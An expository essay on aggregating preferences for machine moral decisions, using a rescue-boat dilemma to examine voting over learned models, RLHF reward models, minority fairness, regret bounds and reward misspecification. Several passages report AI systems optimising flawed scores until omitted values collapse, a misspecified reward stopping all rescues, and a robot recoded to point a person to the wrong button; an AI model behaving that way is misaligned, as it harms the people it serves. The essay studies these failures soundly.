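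To add up these utilities, a designer might set the value of one elderly person's life at 1 for everybody. The average w is then 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.69, and B wins by 1.352 to 1.2. But the designer could just as well set the value of the child's life at 1 for everybody. An elderly person's life is then worth 1/1.15 = 0.870 to the majority and 1/2.5 = 0.4 to the minority, which averages 0.682, and A wins by 0.818 to 0.8. The decision changes from B to A even though nobody's preferences changed. The table adds another scale that looks neutral, on which saving all three people is worth 1 to everybody.

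| Worth 1 to every resident | Site A | Site B | The boat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elderly person's life | 1.2 | 1.352 | B |
| The child's life | 0.818 | 0.8 | A |
| Saving all three people | 0.335 | 0.353 | B |

The scale changes how much each group appears to have at stake. When an elderly person's life is worth 1 to everyone, sending the boat to B means a majority resident loses 0.28 and a minority resident gains 0.8, which is 2.9 times as much. When the child's life is worth 1 instead, the gain is 1.3 times the loss. The majority has 1.5 times as many people, so B wins when this ratio is above 1.5 and A wins when it is below.

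To choose between the scales, a designer would have to know whether minority residents care more about the child than other people do or care less about the elderly pair. The residents' choices between rescues are the same in both cases. A majority vote doesn't require this information and picks A by 60 to 40, but it treats every resident's stake as equal.

### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed that self-driving cars should settle such cases by a vote among models of real people. The car would use their method only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do. The method has four steps:

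1. Data collection. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. Learning. A program fits a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of 23 features, most of them counts of the different characters.
3. Summarisation. The program averages everyone's weights to get a single model.
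4. Aggregation. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the single model to predict how people would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

The third step is there for speed, since a car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models. The fourth uses a voting rule. Different rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters here. Their theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because some voters moved it up their rankings. This includes plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, in which an option earns a point from each voter for every option ranked below it. Under any of these rules, the option with the highest modelled utility wins or ties for first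 place.

The proof relies on the single model ranking options by utility, where each option's utility is a fixed average plus a random error drawn from the same bell curve. If option X has a higher average than option Y, then any ranking with X above Y is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Any sensible voting rule therefore favors X over Y, so the car can skip the vote and choose the option with the highest average utility.

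However, the rules agree only about the single model's imaginary voters, who all share one set of utilities and differ only by random error. A real community can be split. Suppose that the boat's residents answer very consistently, so that an elderly person's life has a utility of 10 on a scale where the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. Residents in the majority then choose A 99.7 per cent of the time, those in the minority almost always choose B, and A wins a vote of the individual models with 59.8 per cent. The averaged model has a w of 1.69, gives B a lead of 1.52, and predicts that 94 per cent of people prefer B. Every voting rule covered by the theorem would choose B, although most residents prefer A.

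Averaging also compares utilities between people in a way that gives more influence to those who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. The Thurstone–Mosteller model fixes the size of the random error, so a consistent person gets larger utilities than someone with the same values who wavers.

To measure how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the single model's choice with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Cases like the split community must therefore be uncommon among these dilemmas, at least judging by the individual models. The test uses no real votes, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on these dilemmas. Errors in the individual models may be a bigger problem.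 In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and five options, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and those trained on 100 did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Visitors to the Moral Machine had made about 14 comparisons each.

Some of the same researchers worked with Min Kyung Lee on WeBuildAI, which applied the approach to a real service. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has to decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the decision: donors, recipient organisations, volunteers who deliver the food, and the charity's staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their individual models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. The system combined the models with a Borda count. With so few voters,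 it can consult every model for each decision and does not need to average them. These voters also understood the decision far better than visitors to a website understand brake failure. But when a few dozen people represent four kinds of stakeholder, the result can depend on how many voters come from each group or how the designers weight them.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Instead of modeling each person separately, developers of language models often pool many people's judgments about which of two answers is better and fit one reward model to them, which scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree for reasons the data do not record, a reward model trained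 this way ranks answers as a Borda count would.

The result follows from how the fitting works. Suppose that people compare every pair of options equally often, and that developers fit the logistic model to the pooled answers. The best-fitting scores are those for which each option's predicted average win rate equals the recorded one:

Σ P_model(X over Y) = Σ P_recorded(X over Y)

Both sums run over all the other options Y. Under the logistic model, a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the options by their recorded win rates. The Borda count gives the same ranking, because an option's points are the number of pairwise contests it wins, summed over all voters.

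With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three, the result can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the survey of the split community includes option C, a slower route to site B that raises the child's chance by only 0.6. All residents prefer B to C. The majority ranks the options A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

- A beats B with 60 per cent of the answers and C with 60 per cent, for an average of 60.
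- B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 70.
- C gets 40 per cent against A and nothing against B, for an average of 20.

The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but 60 per cent actually prefer A to B. Removing C from the survey would make A the winner again. B also has the highest sum when an elderly person's life is worth 1 to everyone, so one could argue that the Borda count reflects how strongly the minority feels. But including a slower route to A in the survey would have favoured A instead, without giving any information about how strongly the majority feels.

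Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. Developers must still decide what to do about the disagreement.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. The paper assumes that each person follows her own logistic model, with a parameter β that measures how reliably she chooses the answer with the higher utility. Higher reliability makes the worst case worse, because people who almost always choose the better answer reveal little about how much better it is.

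The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is roughly β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this by training the model to produce answers that win at least half of their comparisons against any alternative. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the distortion is at least about β even when developers don't limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Developers usually do set a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs of answers people compare.

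These bounds are for the worst case, and a typical loss could be much smaller. In the split community, choosing A achieves 1.2 out of a possible 1.352 on the scale where an elderly person's life is worth 1, a ratio of 1.13. On the scale where the child's life is worth 1, A is the best option. Distortion can therefore be calculated only after choosing a common scale for everyone's utilities, so it cannot determine the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

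### Minorities and strategic answers

Averaging people's weights can also be unfair to minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a population of two groups, with no disagreement within either group. It represents each group's value weights as an arrow of length 1 and measures disagreement by the angle between the two arrows. The groups agree about every pair of outcomes at 0 degrees, disagree about half of the pairs at 90 degrees, and disagree about all of them at 180 degrees. The average of the two arrows, weighted by group size, decides each dispute.

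The share of disputes the minority wins equals the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 40 per cent, this share is 37 per cent when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 26 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart. In the boat community, one group gives an elderly person and a child weights of 1 and 1.15, and the other gives them 1 and 2.5. These groups are about 19 degrees apart, so the minority would win 39.9 per cent of disputes. If everyone is honest, then, averaging gives the minority the smallest share of disputes when the two groups disagree most.

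People who know how the averaging works may misreport their values. If the dispatcher uses the average w of 1.69, the boat goes to B. The majority could claim a w of 0.8, which would lower the average to 1.48 and send the boat to A. The minority could then claim a w of 3 and raise the average to 1.68. Feffer and colleagues show that, in their model, the majority can always find a report that makes the average match its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, no equilibrium exists. For a split of 60 to 40, this happens once the angle reaches about 138 degrees.

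The majority wins completely only if every arrow has the same length, which limits how far anyone can exaggerate. In the boat case, the minority could claim a w of 4 and win even if the majority claimed a w of zero. Whichever group wins, averaging rewards people for misreporting their values. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to misreport, since no car was going to use their answers, but residents whose answers would direct a real boat might have more reason to.

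Feffer and colleagues consider several responses. A designer could use the median w instead of the average, so that no single resident could gain by exaggerating. In the boat community the median is 1.15 and the boat goes to A. In their model, taking the median of each weight also removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method picks one resident at random and follows her preferences. She has no reason to lie, and the minority gets its way 40 per cent of the time, in proportion to its size. Critics object that this leaves a grave decision to chance and ignores everyone else's views. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula will be enough, and want people who disagree to have ways to debate and reconcile their values before anyone combines them.

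### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Some economists multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. The result, called the Nash product, favours options that give everybody something. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the options with the highest product to those with the highest sum. They told American adults that a local health department was considering three proposals for benefiting three groups of equal size, and asked which was "the best compromise". One proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for everybody. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

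When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. The other 63 were for a proposal that neither rule selected. When participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers matched the product. Participants still preferred the product when the chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have made answers matching the sum more likely.

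Part of this preference may come from the word "compromise", which suggests that everyone should get something. The benefits were also measured in money, time or years of life, not in utility. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. A utilitarian who thinks that the first $50 helps a person much more than the next $50 could therefore choose the same proposals. The results are good evidence that people dislike adding up raw benefits when one group gets almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they reject adding up utilities.

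The product's more practical advantage for the dispatcher is that the choice of unit cannot change the ranking, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by the same factor. If everyone's utility for saving nobody is zero, and each group's utility is raised to a power equal to its share of the population, then site A scores 1.2 and site B wins with 0.92^0.6 × 2^0.4 = 1.255. B also wins, by 0.8 to 0.765, when the child's life is worth 1 to everyone.

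With a product, unlike a sum, the choice of zero point can change the decision. Suppose residents count only the improvement over the service's previous boat, which would have gone to A and raised each elderly person's chance by 0.3. This subtracts 0.6 from every utility. A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.32^0.6 × 1.4^0.4 = 0.577, so the boat goes to A. A designer who uses the product no longer has to choose a common unit but has to defend a zero point. The designer must also reject Harsanyi's premises, as the example with 4 and 0 showed.

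The choice between the two rules may rarely affect the decision. Moore and colleagues found that the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 Moral Machine cases, or 0.7 per cent, and in 15 per cent of a collection of everyday dilemmas with several competing values. Both figures are rough because they depend on how the researchers turned each case into utilities.

### Letting groups block an option

Instead of picking a winner, a community could first decide which options it is willing to accept at all. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call this collective consent. In their framework, each voter gives a utility for every option and also states which options she finds acceptable. The output is a set of options of any size, including none. The framework has three reasons for excluding an option:

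- Too few voters find it acceptable.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A decisively better option is available, for instance one that everybody accepts.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues give each group the power to block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. A group of 40 per cent can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it. They also propose a stronger version, which measures the group's size against the option's supporters instead of all the voters. This makes little difference to small groups but guarantees that at least half of the voters approve any option that passes.

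Suppose each group of residents finds the other group's site unacceptable. In the basic version, the minority cannot block A, because it would need to prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to A and it prefers only half. The majority can block B, because it needs to prefer just over 40 per cent of the options to B and it prefers half, so only A is left. In the stronger version, the minority can also block A, and the community consents to nothing. That result may describe the disagreement fairly, but the dispatcher still has to send the boat to one of the sites. The framework looks more useful for setting policy in advance, when people have time to look for an option that both groups can accept.

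Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including 60 cases built from a survey in which 301 people weighed the features of kidney patients. One utilitarian rule accepts an option if its average utility is above the voters' average threshold of acceptability. In 27 of the 60 kidney cases, this rule accepted at least one patient whom a group was entitled to block. Simple majority approval did so in 37. In 60 cases based on Moral Machine answers, neither rule did this. Each of those cases contained at least one option that everybody accepted, so the voters may have had less to disagree about.

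For the kidney figures, the researchers treated a patient as acceptable to a voter whenever the voter's estimated utility for that patient was above zero. A different cut-off could give different results. They also assume that voters are truthful, but a group that can block whatever its members call unacceptable has a reason to say this about options they could accept.

### Keeping several value systems

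Averaging can hide disagreement, and another remedy is to keep the groups separate. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that sorts people into groups while estimating one set of value weights for each group. It alternates between assigning each person to the set that best predicts their choices and adjusting each set to fit the people assigned to it. The program is also designed to keep the sets different from one another, because it could otherwise improve the fit by adding near-copies.

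They tested the program on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. A single set of weights for comfort, time and cost matched 80.7 per cent of the choices, and three sets matched 84.5 per cent. The three sets divided the travellers into about 262 who cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 who cared mostly about time, and 38 who cared mostly about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the group that cared about time as in the whole sample, although the program had no information about the purpose of anyone's journey. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. But the gain in accuracy is fairly small, and adding groups generally improves the fit, so the number of groups remains partly a matter of judgement.

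A later paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as those a firefighter makes while moving through a building. The program learns a separate way of acting for each group. So far the researchers have tested it only on simulated people in two small artificial environments, where it predicted preferences better than the comparison methods did. They report that results varied between runs, and that the program sometimes learned the same behaviour for two groups with different values.

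Separate value systems work well when each person can have her own outcome. A route planner can send one traveller on the fast train and another on the comfortable one. The rescue service has only one boat, so even if a program correctly found the 60 per cent with a w of 1.15 and the 40 per cent with a w of 2.5, the service would still have to choose where to send the boat. Over many accidents it could take turns, following the minority's values in four cases out of ten, but whether people lived or died in a given accident would then depend on whose turn it was.

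## Testing whether small changes in the values change the decision

The two-question survey gave an unrounded w of 1.435. At that value, site B scores 1.148 and site A scores 1.2, so the boat goes to the elderly pair at site A. Each increase of 0.01 in w raises B's score by 0.008, but the boat goes to B only if w exceeds 1.5.

The scores change gradually with w, as does the best option's score, the larger of 1.2 and 0.8w, but the choice switches abruptly at w = 1.5. Two designers who set w at 1.49 and 1.51 would agree almost exactly about how good each rescue is, but would send the boat to different sites. Any rule that picks A at some values of w and B at others has to switch somewhere. A lottery could make the probability of choosing each site change gradually with w, but each draw would still send the boat to one site.

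### How close the boat is to switching

To test a decision, a designer can change one input at a time and find the value at which the two sites tie.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the sites tie |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1.435 | 1.5 |
| Residents who would save one child over one elderly person | 70% | 75% |
| Residents who would save two elderly people over one child | 75% | 70% |
| Child's gain in survival chance | 0.80 | 0.836 |
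| Each elderly person's gain in survival chance | 0.60 | 0.574 |

If a is the log-odds of the first survey share and b the log-odds of the second, the survey equations give w = 1 + a/(a + b). This equals 1.5 exactly when a = b, so the sites tie whenever the two shares are equal. If the first share were 76 per cent instead of 70, w would be 1.51 and the boat would go to B. With w unchanged, the boat would also go to B if the child's survival gain were 0.84 instead of 0.80, because 0.84 × 1.435 = 1.205. An estimate of someone's chances in the water could easily be wrong by 0.04.

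Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. The boat still goes to A if only the first share changes, to 73 per cent, or if only the survival gain changes, to 0.82, but the two changes together give B a score of 1.21.

The estimate of w also has sampling error. With 67 answers to each question, the standard error would be roughly 0.1, so the break-even value, 1.5, is 0.65 standard errors above the estimate, 1.435. If the true w is treated as a draw from a bell curve centred on the estimate, there is a 26 per cent chance that it exceeds 1.5 and that the boat is going to the wrong site. Four times as many answers would cut this chance to about 10 per cent. More answers would not reduce errors that the standard error leaves out, such as a change of mood that affects all the respondents at once, or stop the decision from flipping when a different unit is chosen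 for everyone's utilities.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests the data in a similar way. It calls a ranking robust at a given level if removing that share of the comparisons, however they are chosen, would not change it. Suppose 100 residents answered each of the two boat questions. Removing seven of the 200 answers, all from the 30 residents who would save the elderly person over the child, raises the share who would save the child to 75.3 per cent and sends the boat to B.

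A decision further from the break-even value is harder to change. When w is 7, the value that came from quality-adjusted life years, the boat goes to the child unless the child's survival gain is below 0.17. Small errors no longer affect this decision, but changing the method changed w by much more than sampling error is likely to.

### Inferring one preference from two others

Some surveys are more sensitive to small changes than this one because of the questions they ask. Suppose the service compares a child and an elderly person each with a dog, but never with each other. Suppose also that 99 per cent of residents would save the child over the dog and 98 per cent would save the elderly person over the dog. A Bradley–Terry model subtracts the log-odds, so it predicts that 67 per cent would save the child over the elderly person. If only 98 per cent would save the child over the dog, the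 prediction would fall to 50 per cent.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use the same probabilities in an abstract example. Two models trained on the same data differ slightly in the first probability, with 0.9999 in one and 0.9801 in the other. For the pair that nobody compared, the first model predicts 0.995 and the second predicts 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first prediction, but its own formula gives 0.995.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as the known probabilities approach 0 or 1. The proof covers any model that treats the two options symmetrically and in which the probability of choosing one rises smoothly with the difference between their scores.

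By their formula, a Bradley–Terry prediction changes more than twice as fast as the first probability for only about 7 per cent of possible pairs of probabilities, but those pairs include questions in which both people are almost always chosen over the dog. A designer can avoid the problem by asking directly about the trade-off the machine will face.

### Why a mistake near a tie costs little

A defender of the calculation can accept all these flips but argue that they hardly matter, because the sites are close in value when w is near 1.5 and choosing the wrong one loses little. This loss, called regret, is the true utility of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

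Suppose every option's estimated utility is within ε of its true utility. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's. The best option's true utility can be at most ε above its estimate, and the chosen option's at most ε below its own. The regret is therefore at most 2ε, however many options there are.

If the true w is 1.6, for example, B is worth 1.28 and sending the boat to A has a regret of 0.08, where saving one elderly person is worth 1. Averaged over the bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, the regret from always choosing A is 0.0125, or one elderly person's life in every 80 such accidents. The 26 per cent chance of choosing the wrong site makes the expected loss seem much larger than it is.

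In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee prove a version for an agent that makes a series of decisions, always taking the action with the highest estimated long-run value. If each estimate is within ε of the true value, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later relative to the same reward now. The limit is again 2ε for a single decision, where γ is 0, and rises to 20ε when γ is 0.9 and 200ε when γ is 0.99. Singh and Yee read the result as reassuring because it amounts to a loss of about twice the error at each step.

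They also name two limits. Nobody can calculate ε without knowing the true values, and a policy with a small calculated loss can still fail completely. If an agent's only task is to reach a goal and γ is low, a policy that reaches the goal and one that never does can have nearly the same score.

The argument also assumes that there is one true w. For residents whose w is 2.5, sending the boat to A loses 0.8, even if the service estimated the community's average perfectly. The bound deals well with sampling error, but ε also has to cover every other error, and some of those are large.

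### Features missing from the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a score leaves out something people care about. One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's score because well-being and diversity are harder to measure.

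Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The system shifts attention towards the two attributes in its score. When all four amounts reach 5, the total has risen to 20, and the system appears to be working well. But its score is still rising, so it keeps shifting attention until the amounts are about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, which is less than at the start.

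Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under these conditions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of limited resources.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name. Diminishing returns to each attribute are usually enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the example the loss was small because the amounts could not go below zero.
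- The robot goes on optimising the same score indefinitely.

The result then holds no matter which attributes the designers leave out or how the robot optimises. It does not cover a dispatcher that chooses once between two fixed sites, because the dispatcher has nothing it can push to an extreme. It would be more relevant to a program that ran the rescue service all year. If its score counted lives saved but not the crew's need for rest, the program could keep raising it by lengthening shifts.

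### Mistaking a means for an end

Learned scores can go wrong even when they leave nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example that also fits a rescue service. A boat spends an average of 100 days under repair, earning nothing. Once ready for use, it costs 1 a day in wages. A launch takes one day, earns 1,000 for the people it saves, and sends the boat back for repair. Launching at every opportunity earns 999 over a cycle of 102 days, or 9.8 a day.

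Suppose the program's reward for a ready boat is +50 instead of −1. Under this reward, launching earns 1,050 per cycle, or 10.3 a day, while keeping the boat in harbour earns 50 a day, so the program never launches. An error of about a twentieth of the value of a launch has led to the worst possible true result, −1 a day.

This is consistent with the regret bound. The error was 51 a day, so the bound allows a loss of up to 102 a day, and the actual loss was 10.8. But an error can be small compared with the largest reward and still be larger than the most the program could earn on average.

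Pairwise comparisons can lead a program to confuse the value of an event with the value of what people expect to follow it. People like to see a ready boat because they expect rescues to follow, but the usual way of learning rewards assumes they judged only the events they were shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps from the same starting state and anticipate the future correctly, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. This happens even with unlimited data, and in their three-state example it leads to the worst possible policy. With longer sequences, the program learns a mixture of reward and long-run value.

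They prove severe failure only for that example. They expect it elsewhere when an agent can reach highly rewarding states only rarely but can remain in a state that is merely useful. A survey about who should survive an accident is less likely to cause the confusion than one about how to run the service, because survival is much closer to being an end in itself.

### Long lists and repeated decisions

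The limit of 2ε applies to a list of any length, provided that no estimate is wrong by more than ε. Random errors have no such maximum. Suppose one rescue plan is worth 1.2 and the dispatcher knows its value exactly. The alternatives are worth 1.0 each, and the dispatcher's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single alternative has a 2 per cent chance of appearing better than the good plan. The dispatcher is more likely to choose a worse plan when it considers more alternatives, because the chance that at least one appears better rises to 21 per cent with ten and 90 per cent with a hundred.

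*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers on limiting how hard a program optimises when its objective may be wrong. The rescue service could restrict the dispatcher to a short list of plans that its crews have checked, but it would then lose any better plan not on the list.

A different problem arises when the decision is repeated, because the same group loses every time. If the true w is 1.55, each trip to A has a regret of 0.04. Over 100 identical accidents the regret adds up to 4, which is still small. But all 100 trips go to A, saving on average 120 elderly people and none of the 100 children. If the true w were exactly 1.5, the regret would be zero and still none of the children would be saved, because regret measures only the total loss, not who bears it. Some utilitarians will accept that. A program with a fixed w makes the same choice in every accident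 of this kind, whereas human crews with different views about w would have sent some of the boats to the children.

Errors can also build up when each decision affects the next. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives an upper bound on the gap between an agent's measured performance in training and in use. A reward error of up to φ per step adds H(H + 1)φ to the bound over H steps, which is 110φ for ten steps and 10,100φ for a hundred. The actual gap may be far smaller.

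### A robot that dithered

Switching between two equally good rescues can make both fail, although the bound seems to imply that switching does no harm. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment in which this happened. The experiment used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole in the floor. One robot, called A, could detect the hole. The others stood in for people and headed straight towards it.

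Every half second, A's program simulated about 30 possible actions and their effects on each robot over the next ten seconds. In the simplest version of the design, the program scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Falling into the hole scores 10 and a slow collision scores 4. If A's choice of action doesn't affect the person's danger, A does whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person, even if that means a collision.

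Robot A intercepted a single stand-in for a person every time. The researchers then placed two stand-ins at equal distances from the hole and ran the trial 33 times. *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that A rescued one of them in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although it had time to rescue at least one.

A failed because it started towards one robot, turned towards the other, and lost too much time. The program kept no record of its previous choice, so it decided afresh every half second. In the more successful runs, chance differences in the robots' positions and timing broke the tie. The estimated loss from each turn was small because the two rescues were equally good. But the simulated value of each rescue assumed that A would complete it, and the next recalculation could make A turn away, so the estimates were wrong by as much as the value of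 a whole rescue.

The boat could do the same. With a w of 1.435, it should go to A if the child's survival gain is 0.83 and to B if it is 0.84. If new reports keep moving the estimate between these figures, a dispatcher that recalculates every minute will keep turning the boat round. The designers could prevent this by making the boat continue unless the other site's advantage is large enough to make up for the lost time. A reader of Winfield's account quoted a similar remedy from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

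Winfield and colleagues deliberately added no rule for choosing which of the two to rescue, because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine such a rule. That is reasonable for a rule about whose life comes first. But a rule to finish the rescue already under way doesn't rank one life above the other, so engineers could have added it without ethical advice.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) presents a formal model of the same kind of program, which ranks individuals first and then outcomes. The researchers used software to verify that the model protects people from harm whenever it can. A strict ranking of individuals would end the dithering, but it would also favour the same person in every tie. The verification checks that the program follows its priorities, but someone outside the system still has to choose them.

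### Reversing the values with one line of code

A small edit to a program can greatly change the values it acts on. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a person who had to press one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, her assistant, knew the answer and could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one.

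The assistant's program predicts where both of them will end up after each action. It gives each a score between 0 and 1 that rises with distance from the wrong button. One line of code then turns the two scores into the value of the action:

- If the value is the person's score, the assistant points to the correct button when she heads for the wrong one.
- If the value is the assistant's own score, it goes to the correct button itself and ignores her.
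- If the value is minus the person's score, it points her to the wrong button when she heads for the correct one.

The experiment shows that a program that can predict how to help someone can use the same predictions to harm her. It doesn't show that the robot was close to a break-even value, because the edit changed the weight on the person's interests from 1 to 0 or −1. In the dispatcher, a mistaken minus sign in front of w would send the boat to the elderly pair however many children were at site B. Varying w around 1.435 wouldn't reveal the error, because anyone running that test assumes that the program uses w correctly. To find it, the service would have to run the installed program on cases with obvious answers, such as ten children against one elderly person.

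Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they operate. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the break-even value. The rescue service could announce that, in an accident like this one, the boat goes to the elderly pair unless saving a child is worth more than 1.5 times as much as saving an elderly person. Residents could object to that rule without understanding log-odds, but they would also learn how far they would have to exaggerate in the next survey to change the result. A single figure is enough only when one weight is uncertain. With five uncertain weights, the service would have to explain a boundary in five dimensions, which is much harder. Features missing from the model have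 no break-even value, so publishing can't cover them.

Designers can also give the program a probability distribution for w instead of a single figure. This alone doesn't change the decision, because a dispatcher that maximises expected utility uses only the average w, and with an average of 1.435 it still sends the boat to A. The uncertainty can change the choice only if the program uses it in some other way.

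Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from population ethics, which compares groups of different sizes and levels of happiness. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that imply a circular ranking, in which each population in a series is better than the one before but the first is better than the last. No consistent ranking can satisfy every principle in such a set.

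Eckersley therefore gives the machine a probability that one outcome is better than another, but this can't remove the conflict. If n judgements form a circle, every consistent ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one judgement must then be violated with a probability of 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent for a circle of four. The boat case contains no such circle, since the same three people are in danger whatever the dispatcher does. Its uncertainty comes from the survey, but the dispatcher could still use the decision rules Eckersley suggests.

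Under one of these rules, the machine takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin of probability, and otherwise asks for supervision. Site A is 74 per cent likely to be better and site B 26 per cent, so the machine sends the boat to A if the margin is 40 points and asks for supervision if it is 50. The rule ignores how much better each option might be. If w had a 70 per cent chance of being 1.4 and a 30 per cent chance of being 4, the machine would still send the boat to A with a 40-point margin, even though the average w would be 2.18 and B's expected utility would be 1.74 to A's 1.2.

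Another rule chooses at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, in proportion to their probabilities. Eckersley's reason is that the machine's errors would then not always favour the same objective. Over 100 accidents, the boat would go to A about 74 times and to B about 26 times, and would save about 89 elderly people and 21 children instead of 120 elderly people and no children. If w is 1.435, this lowers the expected value by about 0.013 per accident. Anyone who objects to the same group losing every time may think this loss is worth accepting.

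More cautious rules are based on the worst case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training a program to minimize its largest possible regret. It proves that this prevents a failure in which a program that is nearly optimal on average pursues the wrong goal in situations that were rare in training. For the boat, the result depends on the ends of the range of w that the designer considers possible, however unlikely those values are. If w lies between 1 and 2.5, the largest regret is 0.8 for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B, so the boat goes to B. If the range ends at 1.8 instead, the largest regret for choosing A falls to 0.24, so the boat goes to A.

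Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot might destroy any amount of an attribute that its score omits for a tiny gain in that score, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed outcome, though this gains nothing. They get better results by assuming that the robot wastes no resources and works slowly enough for a person to revise its score at regular intervals. The person keeps the score focused on whatever matters most at the time, and stops the robot when no revision would help. Alternatively, a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged can safely improve the rest, but someone would have to tell it how to protect things that nobody has listed. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state if the assumptions of both hold.

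The remaining remedy is to pass close decisions to a person, but a mistake about w does the least harm when a decision is close. In the boat case, even a supervisor who knew the true w could add only 0.0125 to the expected utility of an accident. If waiting for her answer reduced everyone's survival gains by a little over 1 per cent, the delay would cancel that benefit. Eckersley adds that human supervisors often miss important principles, and that people may not question a machine's advice enough.

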